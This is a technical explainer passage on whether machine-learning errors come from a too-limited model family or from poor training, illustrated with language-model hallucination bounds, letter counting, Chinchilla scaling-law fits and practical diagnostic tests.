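When prompts ask for the decryption of random messages, nearly all of the error comes from poor fit. As with the encrypted bits, the family contains a perfect predictor, so opt(G) is close to zero. But a model that can't break the encryption does no better than chance, so err_iiv is close to 50%. If the model is calibrated and the training data always give an answer, the theorem implies that almost all of its answers are wrong.

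A model can also fit poorly even when its classification error, err_iiv, is low. In the birthday example, suppose a model gives the right date a probability of 1% and each wrong date about 0.272%. The threshold of 1/364 is about 0.275%, so the classifier accepts only the right date and makes no mistakes. Yet the model generates a wrong date 99% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem because δ is 0.99.

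### How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK?

The 2025 version used letter counting as its example of a poor model. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which the company trained to reason before answering, spelled out the word, checked each letter and counted one D. The 2025 version concluded that R1 was the better model for the task, assuming the two had similar training data. It also noted that language models receive text as tokens, here D/EEP/SEE/K, instead of letters.

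This comparison can't show that V3's family is poor. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's pretrained base model further, first on examples of long reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The architecture stayed the same, so R1's weights are one possible setting of V3's parameters. If both models are allowed to write intermediate text, their shared family includes R1, which counts the Ds correctly.

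The comparison doesn't cleanly show a poor fit either. The prompt asked for only the number, so V3 had to answer at once while R1 wrote a long chain of thought first. V3 might also have counted correctly if it had spelled out the word. Separating the effect of R1's extra training from that of the intermediate steps would require testing both models with and without those steps.

A construction shows that some setting of the weights can count letters in ordinary words without intermediate text, a question R1's success leaves open. Each token's vector can store how often each of the 26 letters occurs in that token. For D/EEP/SEE/K, the counts for the letter D are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Attention with equal weights averages them to ¼, and a feed-forward network can work out the total from this average and the number of tokens, since both take only a few values in ordinary words. For a vocabulary of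 130,000 tokens, the table of letter counts has about 3.4 million entries, compared with V3's 671 billion parameters.

Tokenization therefore doesn't make the model family poor for this task, though it can make the task hard to learn. The journal version drops the comparison of V3 with R1 and attributes letter-counting errors to tokens. Its illustration pairs these errors with a straight line that fails to separate the inside of a circle from the outside, which would make them examples of approximation error, but the construction contradicts that.

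*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) provides experimental evidence of poor fit. It compares pairs of models trained on the same text in the same order. One model in each pair had ordinary token vectors, while the other also received information about each token's first 16 bytes, which for English text are its first 16 letters. In the largest pair, with about 800 million parameters, accuracy at counting letters was 12.6% for the ordinary model and 27.4% for the modified one. When asked how many Rs are in "strawberry", the ordinary model answered 2 and the modified one correctly answered 3.

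In both designs, the layers above receive one vector per token. After training, one could compute the modified vectors once and store them in an ordinary table, and the ordinary design would then give exactly the same answers. The ordinary family therefore contains a model that scores 27.4%, so at least 14.8 points of the ordinary model's error came from poor fit. The remaining error could come from poor fit or from the limits of the family. Neither model could spell words backward.

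Rabe and colleagues suggest that ordinary training has trouble with spelling because the model has to learn the spelling of each token separately. A token's number contains no information about its letters, and GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" differently depending on capital letters, spaces and punctuation. The variants they list contain 22 distinct tokens.

A language model may miscount letters even if it has learned how words are spelled. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used letter counting to study why language models often fail at simple symbolic tasks. In models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 series, it found information about letters in the internal vectors, but no attention heads that specialize in passing that information on. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) studied models that failed to count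 repetitions of a whole token, and traced the failure to the way information moves through the network. Counting whole tokens requires no knowledge of spelling, so tokenization can't explain that failure and is unlikely to be the only reason that models miscount.

Newer models do better, but unevenly. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested nine advanced models on practical tasks that depend on single characters, such as reading maps made of text, and still found difficulties that they attribute to tokenization. In *SyntaxBench* (October 2026), five models that reason before answering averaged between 65% and 82% on character-level tasks when given four worked examples. Reasoning clearly helped DeepSeek-R1, but it made no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks the model had nearly mastered, and it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognizing palindromes by 6.6 points. None of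 the 11 combinations of model and reasoning mode mastered extracting the characters at given positions. These scores do not include the strongest models of late 2026.

### Birthdays that appear only once

The spelling of a common word is in the training data in some form, so a model could learn it with better training. If someone's birthday is absent from the data, nothing else in the data would reveal it. Kalai and colleagues call facts like birthdays arbitrary, and model them by giving each prompt one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others.

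They treat arbitrary facts separately from poor models, as a case of estimation error. In principle, some setting of a large network's parameters gets every birthday right, so the family is adequate. But as with the 1,000 points labeled by coin tosses, the data give no reason to choose that setting over the many others that fit equally well. By a strict definition the trained model is a poor fit, but changing the loss, the starting weights or the length of training would not help. The model needs the missing fact or a way to look it up. Otherwise, it has to abstain.

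The bound for arbitrary facts uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of prompts answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N. Alan Turing devised the idea behind it. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many others that the sample missed, and the singleton rate estimates how likely the next fact is to be new. With a probability of at least 99%,

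err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and there are a billion training examples, a calibrated model gets at least 18.9% wrong. With a million examples, the bound falls to 7.7% because the correction for sample size is much larger. The theorem also has a converse, which shows that a simple method has an error of at most about the singleton rate if it memorizes the known answers and guesses evenly among the possible answers to other questions.

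Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved a related result in 2024 for a setting without prompts or abstention. *Innovation* (2026) summarizes it as saying that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the total probability of the facts missing from its training data, and adds further lower bounds. Experiments broadly agree with the theory. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that in simulations by Miao and Kearns, changing the share of new facts in the training set changed the hallucination rate as predicted.

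### Invented references and limited memory

The singleton rate doesn't explain well why language models have often invented books and articles. Kalai and colleagues point out that a publication usually appears in many places, such as reference lists, personal web pages and announcements, so few should be singletons. They suggest that poor representation could be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They don't test this suggestion, and it leaves open whether the network lacks the capacity to store the titles or training failed to store them.

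*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows how a lack of capacity could produce confident false answers. In its model, a system with limited memory has to tell a set of known facts from a much larger set of plausible false claims. The facts follow no pattern, and every claim outside the set counts as false, so the system never has to guess about facts it hasn't seen. The memory it needs per fact equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of scores it gives to facts and to false claims. If it accepts every fact and a share ε of the false claims, this comes to log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. Accepting only 1% of false claims takes about 6.6 bits, and accepting 0.1% takes about 10.

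Guo and Li prove that the best use of limited memory under logarithmic loss, the usual loss in training language models, is to give all facts high confidence, most false claims none, and the remaining false claims the same confidence as the facts. This gives a lower loss than forgetting some facts or becoming less certain about everything. They found this pattern of confidence in small transformers trained on random strings and in larger pretrained models that they trained further on made-up identification numbers and real book numbers.

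If memory is fixed, this is a poor family, because even its best member makes confident mistakes. But large models have billions of parameters, and Guo and Li argue that only a small part of that memory is available for any one kind of fact. Training discourages pure memorization, and general knowledge of language takes up memory first because it lowers the loss more. Both effects depend on training, so training the same network differently could leave more room for the same facts. Guo and Li recommend further training on those facts, and to the extent that this works, the original model was a poor fit.

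Rewording a question can help identify the cause of a false answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a confident error a semantic illusion if some equivalent wording, instruction or decoding setting produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none does. If a model gives the right reference when someone rewords the question, its weights probably contain that reference, so missing data and limited memory are poor explanations for the error. When there are few possible answers, though, the right one could be a lucky guess. A confabulation could come from missing data, limited memory or poor training. In tests of 14 methods for dealing with hallucinations, confabulations were the hardest errors to correct, even with outside information.

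### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some critics attribute false answers to the model family itself. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) argues that hallucination is an inevitable result of the transformer architecture. It cites a 2024 theorem by Ziwei Xu and colleagues that no language model can learn every computable function. But that theorem applies to computable predictors in general, not specifically to transformers. It also proves only that every model fails on some possible set of true answers, which reveals little about a model's error on the questions people ask.

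Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues more narrowly that hallucinations may be correctable when new questions resemble the training data, but not in an unbounded world that keeps producing unfamiliar cases. A model can fail on such cases even when its family includes members that would handle them correctly, because the old data can't show which members those are.

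Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. A program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise responds "I don't know" never hallucinates. Whether a model can answer a question correctly is therefore separate from whether it responds when it can't. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When the instructions gave no credit for abstaining, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. The two models were therefore about equally able to answer correctly, and the large difference in false answers arose because GPT-5-mini abstained more often. Ranking models by accuracy under the original instructions would still favor o4-mini, which is why Kalai and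 colleagues want tests to state a penalty for wrong answers.

When a model's confidence doesn't reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones, abstaining to avoid errors also discards correct answers. A model that reports 75% confidence in every answer and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to withhold. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25%. Reducing that rate to 5% by abstaining meant giving up 52% of the correct answers. A better model family or a better fit could lower the error rate without that loss.

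## How much of a language model's loss comes from its size and how much from its training?

Choosing between a better family and a better fit also means dividing limited computation between a larger network and a longer training run. Developers of language models make this choice using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many smaller training runs. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, about 14%, and lowering the loss by 0.05 makes that probability about 5% larger.

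Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted their losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The form follows the division of error into approximation, estimation and optimization error, with the last two merged. E is the noise floor, the loss that remains because nobody can fully predict text. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss of a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters. The data term, B/D^β, comes from training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. On this reading, the size term measures how poor the family is and the data term how poor the fit is.

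### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The size term is 406.4/(2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34, or about 0.05, and the data term is 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.28, or about 0.25. Over 80% of Gopher's loss above the floor therefore came from its training. Doubling the parameters would have lowered the loss by 0.011, and doubling the tokens would have lowered it by 0.044. Either change would have doubled the training compute.

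Developers had been doing the opposite. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised that developers with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly as much compute as Gopher. The formula's size and data terms for Chinchilla are about 0.08 and 0.16, so it predicts a loss of 1.94, against 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts, and correctly answered 67.6% of the exam questions in the MMLU benchmark, against 60.0% for Gopher.

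That result points to a poor fit even without the formula. Both networks have 80 layers, but Gopher's are twice as wide and have twice as many attention heads. If the surplus weights were set to zero, with some rescaling, a network of Gopher's shape could compute nearly the same function as Chinchilla, apart from a slightly different vocabulary. As with the 34-layer image network, the larger family contained a better model than the one training found. The size of the gap is less certain. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which may have included some of the test material.

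### Refitting the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published figure and fitted the same formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original search for the constants stopped before it converged because it averaged the fitting losses instead of summing them. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflated the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The published law was a poor fit, since better constants for the same formula existed.

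The table gives the terms under both sets of constants. The last row is a hypothetical small model with a very long training run.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Size term, 2022 | Data term, 2022 | Size term, refit | Data term, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.1 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1,875 | 0.175 | 0.084 | 0.173 | 0.032 |

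Under the refit, Gopher's data term is still larger than its size term, but by a factor of 2.6 instead of nearly five. Chinchilla's size term is now larger than its data term. A budget is well divided when 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would lower the loss equally, which happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term. For Chinchilla, the two products are almost equal under the refit. Under the 2022 constants, the data product is 60% larger than the size product, and the best ratio would have been about 70 tokens per parameter. The team's other two methods gave a ratio of about 20, which is also what Chinchilla used.

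With the refit constants, an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.949, lower than Chinchilla's 1.974, so enough extra size could have made up for the missing data. The rounded 2022 constants led to the opposite conclusion because they put the infinite model at 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937.

The last row of the table is closer to current practice. Twenty tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now train some models far beyond that ratio to get small models that are cheap to run. According to the formula, such models are limited mainly by their size, but this extrapolates far beyond the runs used to fit it, which had at most about 500 billion tokens.

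Even a careful fit may not determine the constants precisely. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit did. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest training budget, the computation needed to reach a given loss differed between equally good fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of that difference arose because standard searches had missed the minimum, but on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. However, according to Mlodozeniec and Frei, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters fairly robust to such discrepancies.

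### Does the size term measure the family?

The formula describes trained models, and nobody has observed the best transformer with N parameters. The fit estimates the loss that a given training method would approach with unlimited data. If the formula extrapolates correctly, E plus the size term is an upper limit on the loss of the best transformer of that size, which may be much better than any model that training finds.

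If models of every size failed in the same way regardless of how much data they were trained on, the fitted formula would include the resulting loss in E, as if the text itself were unpredictable. For example, if the training text included encrypted messages followed by their decryptions, trained models of every size would guess the decryptions, even though a network with the key in its weights could predict them.

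One way to test the reading is to change the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, because neither the floor nor the family depends on it. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimizers. Fitting each optimizer separately gave floors between 1.80 and 2.11, which can't all be the entropy of the same text. But those fits were unstable, and leaving out a single run shifted A and α together. So they kept the constants from AdamW, the standard optimizer, and gave each of the others two multipliers, one on N and one on D. Across two model designs, the multipliers on N were between 0.95 and 1.02, and those on D were between 1.16 and 2.57.

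A better optimizer thus acted like more data and hardly like a bigger model, as Hoffmann and colleagues' interpretation predicts. The shared formula also more than halved the error in predicting the 1.5-billion-parameter models from smaller ones, though it was less accurate on the runs used to fit it. This comparison would still not reveal a weakness that all five optimizers share.

Theory supports this reading only in simple cases. Volkova and colleagues prove it for gradient descent on a convex quadratic loss, where a smaller model can adjust only the most important directions. The loss from the other directions is approximation error, and more training steps reduce only the rest. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) points out that no rigorous analysis of scaling laws yet covers transformers.

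### When size and data interact

The formula also assumes that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on a public set of 404 runs and found that increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains added up. They propose

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k,

which is the old formula when k = 1. On that set and on a grid of their own, the best k was between 0.31 and 0.45. For the three largest runs of their own grid, the average prediction error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. An error of 5% in a loss near 2 is 0.1, more than the whole size term of Gopher or Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues had found better constants for the formula; these results suggest that the family of formulas was poor as well.

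With k below 1, the loss no longer splits into a part for size and a part for data. For example, if k = ½, the size term A/N^α is 0.09 and the data term B/D^β is 0.16, then the loss above the floor is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Unlimited data would reduce it by 0.2, to √0.09 = 0.3, and unlimited size would reduce it by 0.1, to √0.16 = 0.4. These reductions add up to 0.3, and the other 0.2 disappears only if both size and data are unlimited.

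The division into poor family and poor fit still works, because it counts approximation error first, at 0.3, and assigns the remaining 0.2 to poor fit. But poor fit now depends on the size of the model. If the model grows until the size quantity shrinks to zero, while the data stay the same, poor fit rises from 0.2 to 0.4 even though the total loss falls. This agrees with the classical expectation that a larger family is harder to fit, which the additive formula rules out.

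The new formula also lowers the estimate of the floor, E. It drops from 1.75 to 1.14 on the grid of Videau and colleagues, and from 0.45 to 0.03 on the public set. None of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data can't separate a constant floor from a term that falls very slowly. For this reason, Videau and colleagues don't take 0.03 to mean that text is almost perfectly predictable.

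On the original Chinchilla measurements, the interaction is weaker (k = 0.77) and the new formula predicts only about as well as the old one. Even on these measurements, the estimated floor is 1.69 in the 2022 fit, 1.82 in the refit, and 1.91 or 1.85 in the fits of Videau and colleagues, depending on the formula. The 0.22 range is over four times Gopher's size term. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that a trained model's loss gives only an upper bound on the floor. It avoids part of the difficulty by deriving the data term's exponent from measured properties of text, such as how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows.

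### What ensembles recover

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the loss without relying on the formula's two terms. They combined models of the same size, most of which differed only in random seed, into an ensemble by averaging their log-probabilities. The ensemble has a lower loss than its members have on average. The difference is the loss due to disagreement between runs, and it can be measured without estimating the floor. The ensemble's remaining loss above the floor is error that the members share.

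Splitting the loss into disagreement between runs and error they share does not fully separate poor fit from the family's limits. A pooled prediction may lie outside the family, as the average of two regression stumps does, so an ensemble can remove some of the family's own error. A training failure that affects every run in the same way also remains in the shared error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues add that the size term could describe either the shared error alone or all of the loss above the floor, and that they can't determine which from their loss curves.

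Disagreement between training runs falls more slowly with model size than the error the runs share. In one series of models trained on web text, a tenfold increase in parameters cut disagreement by 31% and shared error by 42%. As models grow, a larger share of their remaining error therefore varies from run to run, though the exact share depends on the assumed floor on the loss.

Ensembles also show that the data term depends on more than the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared increasingly large single models with increasingly large ensembles trained on the same text, and the ensembles approached a lower loss. A large enough single network could in principle run all the members side by side, so the single models' higher limit comes from poor fit, and the text already contained the information they missed.

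*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) divides the loss in another way, into three parts, only one of which shrinks steadily with model size. That part makes up a smaller share of the loss in larger models, which may explain why they deviate from the power law. But all three parts are properties of trained models, so they don't separate what a model family can't express from what training missed.

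### Tasks that the average hides

Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a yes-or-no question that a model can only guess. The loss on each guess is ln 2, or 0.69, so the failure adds 0.00007 to the average loss, about 1/700 of Gopher's size term. A model family could be unable to do the task without any visible effect on the scaling curve. If models of every size failed at it, the fitted floor would include even that small amount.

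Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile but scored lower on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics (32% against 37%) and formal logic (33.3% against 35.7%). Gaps this small could be chance. Differences within the loss are clearer. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues grouped tokens by how hard they were to predict, disagreement between runs fell more slowly with size on the hard ones. A single exponent for all text averages over these groups, so the easy tokens can improve at the expected rate while the hard ones improve more slowly.

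## How can one tell which failure a given model has?

A developer whose model fails at a particular task learns more from a series of smaller tests than from a scaling law. Fitting a scaling law takes dozens of training runs, and the average loss can hide a complete failure at one task. The first of the smaller tests take minutes and check for faults in the data and code. Later tests take more work but can distinguish a poor family from a poor fit.

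One can seldom tell from accuracy alone why a model fails. Kozachinskiy and colleagues note that accuracy that fluctuates and never becomes acceptable can come from overfitting, a rugged loss surface, or a model family in which no weights compute the right answer. The Full Stack Deep Learning lecture *Troubleshooting Deep Neural Networks* adds noisy labels and badly split data. Because these causes look similar, it recommends starting with a simple model and adding complexity gradually.

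Much of the published advice is based on experience rather than experiments. In *Hacker’s guide to DL*, Isola (2024) describes his lecture as "personal opinions and anecdotes", and Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* says that getting networks to work well involves a lot of guesswork. However, one can work out what a given outcome proves mostly by logic.

### Estimate the noise floor

Only error above the noise floor needs a diagnosis. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2022) imagines a speech recognizer with 15% training error and 30% test error. If nobody can understand 14% of the recordings, the training error is only 1 point above the floor, and the main problem is the gap between training and test error. If every recording is clear, all 15 points of training error also need explaining.

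The floor can't be higher than the error someone has already achieved from the same input. In another of Ng's examples, an experienced doctor misreads 5% of a set of X-rays and a team of doctors misreads 2%, so the floor is at most 2%, assuming the team saw only the X-rays. If the doctors also knew the patients' histories, the floor for a model that sees only the X-rays could be higher than 2%.

In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Andrej Karpathy suggests labeling the test data twice and scoring one set of labels against the other. The disagreement rate overstates the lowest error a model could reach. If two people each mislabel a random 5% of yes-or-no examples, they disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of them, but a perfect rule would have an error of only 5% against either person's labels. Mistakes that both people make don't show up as disagreement.

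Repeated inputs with conflicting labels set a lower limit on training error. If the same message appears ten times in the training data, seven times as spam and three times as legitimate mail, every predictor that uses only the message gets at least three of the ten wrong. Adding up these minority counts across all repeated messages gives the limit for the whole training set.

### Compare training error with test error

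Ng calls the training error minus the floor "avoidable bias" and the test error minus the training error "variance". Avoidable bias combines approximation error with optimization error, and his simplest remedy for it is a larger model. That remedy suits a poor family, but the cause may instead be that training failed to find good weights. A line has a high training error on the disc because no line can do better, while the transformer that failed at 8-bit parity had a high training error because training missed weights that would have worked.

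Training error shows which failure a model has when the search is guaranteed to find the lowest training error in the family. That minimum is at most the training error of the family's best member g, which on average over samples equals g's true error. So a high minimum on a large sample means that the best-in-family error is high too. Linear regression with squared error has this guarantee, but neural network training doesn't.

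Repeating the comparison with different amounts of data helps. *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Ng, describes two typical patterns. With overfitting, the test error is far above the training error and still falling as the sample grows, so more data should help. In the other pattern, the two errors are close together and both too high, so more data of the same kind won't help much. The curves don't show whether the family or the search is responsible for this second pattern. *Practical methodology*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, recommends doubling the sample between runs because small additions of data rarely have a visible effect.

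### Check for label noise and shifted test data

Wrong labels can be mistaken for either failure. If 10% of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, a model that has learned the right rule will still have a training error of about 10%, as if its family were too simple or its training had stalled. A larger model may memorize the wrong labels, which gives it a low training error and a high test error, as in overfitting.

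Test data from a different source can be just as misleading. Ng's example is a cat detector with an error of 1% on its training images and 10% on photographs from users' phones. Much of this gap may come from the change of source rather than from overfitting. Collecting more images from the original source may then change nothing, which could make the model family look poor. Ng recommends keeping some images from the training source out of training. If the error on these is 1.5%, overfitting accounts for half a point of the gap and the change of source for the other 8.5 points.

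A shift in the inputs can also expose a poor model family. For example, a line that did well in one wedge of the disc did badly on the whole disc. So a drop in accuracy on new inputs doesn't prove that the data are the only problem.

Looking at individual mistakes often reveals faults that error rates don't show. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a network that read house numbers in Google's Street View photographs. It could skip photographs as long as it kept 98% accuracy on the rest, and it was answering fewer than 90% of all the photographs. Training and test error were almost equal, which suggested that the model was too small or badly trained. The developers then looked at the training images on which the network was most confidently wrong. In most of them, an earlier step had cropped the picture too tightly, so that "1849" might appear as "849". When the developers widened the crop,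 the share of photographs that the network answered rose by ten percentage points. No network could have read the cropped digits, so the tight crop had raised the noise floor.

### Fit a handful of examples exactly

The next test is to train on a few examples, perhaps only two, until the model gets them all right. A classifier can fit a single example by adjusting only the offsets in its output layer, so failure here usually means a bug. Karpathy also suggests checking that a classifier with ten equally likely classes has a loss of about ln 10, or 2.30, before training, and that a model trained with all its inputs set to zero does worse than one trained on the real inputs.

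A model can also fail this test because its family is poor. For example, no line separates the four cases of exclusive-or. For a linear rule, linear programming can distinguish this failure from a training defect by checking whether any line separates the cases.

Passing the test reveals little about the family, since even a line can fit any labels on three non-collinear points of the disc. Similarly, Altabaa and colleagues note that a large enough transformer may solve a task at any one input size by memorizing a lookup table. A model has to succeed on fresh examples to show that its family contains the general rule.

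Passing also does not prove that the code is correct. Karpathy mentions programs that mirror images at random without swapping labels such as "left" and "right". The network can still work fairly well, because it learns to recognize mirrored images and reverses its answers for them.

### Train longer and from several starting points

If another run of the same design reaches a lower training error than the original run, the original's optimization error is at least the difference between the two. The test is inconclusive if all the runs are equally bad, since that result doesn't establish either failure.

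Ng warns in his slides that it is often very hard to tell from the loss curve whether training has converged, so the curve is a poor guide to when to stop. Karpathy once accidentally left a model training over the winter break and found in January that it had become the best of its kind. This is only an anecdote, but it fits his general experience that networks keep improving for longer than people expect.

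Goodfellow and colleagues say the step size, or learning rate, deserves attention before any other setting. If it is too large, the training error can rise. If it is too small, training is slow and may get permanently stuck at a high error, an effect they call poorly understood. Training ten times as long with a step size that is too small may therefore miss a solution that a larger one would find quickly.

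The number of starting points needed depends on how rare success is. If a run succeeds with probability p, then k independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Five failed runs are enough to rule out only success rates above about 45% with 95% confidence. If one run in 25 succeeds, it takes 74 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Runs can all end at the same error without having reached the limit of the family. On large hidden parities, for example, every run ends near the error of guessing even though the family contains a perfect predictor. Widely varying results are more informative, because if some runs succeed, the family is good enough and the failures are poor fits.

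### Enlarge the family

Goodfellow and colleagues advise adding layers or units when the training error is too high. The advice applies only if there is no regularization (discouraging complicated fits, for instance by penalizing large weights) and one is confident that the optimizer is working correctly, which is usually what is in doubt.

A larger model may do better because it can represent more or because it is easier to train. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, student networks stopped getting stuck during training when they had two extra hidden units, even though the smaller students could already represent their teachers exactly. Karpathy also reports that larger models, stopped early, have sometimes done much better than smaller ones on new data.

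One way to separate the two explanations is to train the small model on the large model's outputs, as Ba and Caruana did for speech. If the small model then beats its earlier result, at least that much of its original error came from poor fit. If it doesn't, the small family may be too poor, or the new training may also have failed to find a good fit.

A larger model's failure to do better is also inconclusive, partly because some additions don't enlarge the family. On the disc, a linear rule given a thousand new inputs, each a weighted sum of x and y, could still represent only straight lines.

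### Start from a hand-built solution

If a task has a known algorithm, one may be able to write suitable weights for the model by hand. Their error on fresh data is an upper limit on the best-in-family error, so if it is low, the family is good enough. The test should use the same number format as training, since some hand-written weights work only at extreme precision.

The next step is to compare the hand-built model's training loss with the trained model's. If the hand-built model has the lower loss, the search failed. If it makes fewer mistakes but has a higher loss, the surrogate loss is the problem, and a better optimizer could make the results worse.

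Any better member of the family can replace a hand-built one. In Ng's slides, logistic regression misclassifies 2% of spam and an unacceptable 2% of legitimate mail. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which trains the same kind of rule with the hinge loss, misclassifies 10% of spam but only 0.01% of legitimate mail. The developer prefers the SVM's results but wants to keep using logistic regression. Evaluating the logistic regression objective at the SVM's weights shows whether the search missed a better value or whether the objective itself gives the worse filter a better value.

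One can also continue training from the hand-built weights. If the model stays accurate, the solution is stable under training, and the difficulty is reaching it from the usual starting point. If the model loses accuracy while its training loss falls, another solution has a lower loss or the model is overfitting. If its training loss rises, the steps are probably too large for a narrow minimum, and a smaller step size should keep the model there. Adding random changes of increasing size to the weights before training shows how close to the solution training has to start in order to reach it.

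The same comparison applies to models that search for an answer after training. Ng's example is a speech system that can score any sentence and searches for the one with the highest score, but can't check them all. Someone says "I love machine learning", and the system returns "I love robots". If the correct sentence has the higher score, the search failed to find it. Otherwise, the scores are wrong. If 95% of a system's mistakes come from the scores, a better search can remove only about 5% of them.

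Nobody can write by hand the weights for a task like recognizing cats. A network of the same design that was pretrained, or trained to imitate another model, may supply a better member of the family. If no such network is available, this test can't be run.

### Supervise the intermediate steps

If the task breaks down into steps, one can add labels for the intermediate results during training and still judge the model only by its final answer. If the model succeeds, the original family was good enough, provided that the model receives the same input and does the same amount of computation when it answers. Altabaa and colleagues' edge-existence experiment shows why this condition matters, because the version with extra labels also moved the question to the front. Letting a model write out its steps before answering is a different test, because it enlarges the family.

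Failure is less informative, because the model may be too small or the labels may describe steps that suit a person but not the network. For example, a transformer might be able to solve a problem by averaging over the whole input but have trouble imitating a method that processes one symbol at a time.

### Optimize directly on the test answers

As a last test, one can train a copy of the model on the test questions and their correct answers, then discard the copy. Because the copy doesn't need to generalize, any error it still makes on those questions comes from the model family, the search or noise in the labels.

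If the test set contains every possible input, such as all 256 strings of 8 bits, the copy's error, weighted by how often each input occurs, is an upper limit on the best-in-family error. With a smaller test set, it is an upper limit only on the best error for those inputs, because the copy can memorize them. Checking whether the copy has learned the rule then requires fresh examples.

A high remaining error doesn't prove that the family is poor unless the search is guaranteed to find the minimum. Training with another loss may succeed, as it did with the freely optimized document vectors.

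### An invented diagnosis

This example and its numbers are invented. A delivery company uses eight-digit parcel numbers. A number is valid if the sum of its first seven digits ends in the eighth digit. A small network takes the eight digits as input and predicts whether the number is valid. It has one hidden layer of 64 ReLUs and 641 parameters in total, and is trained on 200,000 examples, half of them valid.

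1. **Noise floor.** The labels come from a scanner that sometimes makes random errors. Two independent scans of 10,000 parcels disagree on 392 labels, or 3.92%, which corresponds to an error rate of 2% per scan. The floor is therefore about 2%.
2. **Training and test error.** The network has a training error of 48.7% and a test error of 49.3%, barely better than guessing. The small gap rules out overfitting as the main cause. The test parcels come from the same depots as the training parcels.
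3. **A handful of examples.** The network fits 20 examples perfectly, so there is no obvious defect in the code.
4. **Longer training.** Ten runs from new starting points, each ten times as long as the first, all end with training errors between 48.1% and 48.8%.
5. **A larger family.** With 1,024 hidden units, the training error falls to 4.1% and the test error to 4.6%.

The team concludes that 64 units are too few, meaning that the model family is poor. This conclusion fits all five results, but the larger network might have done better only because it was easier to train.

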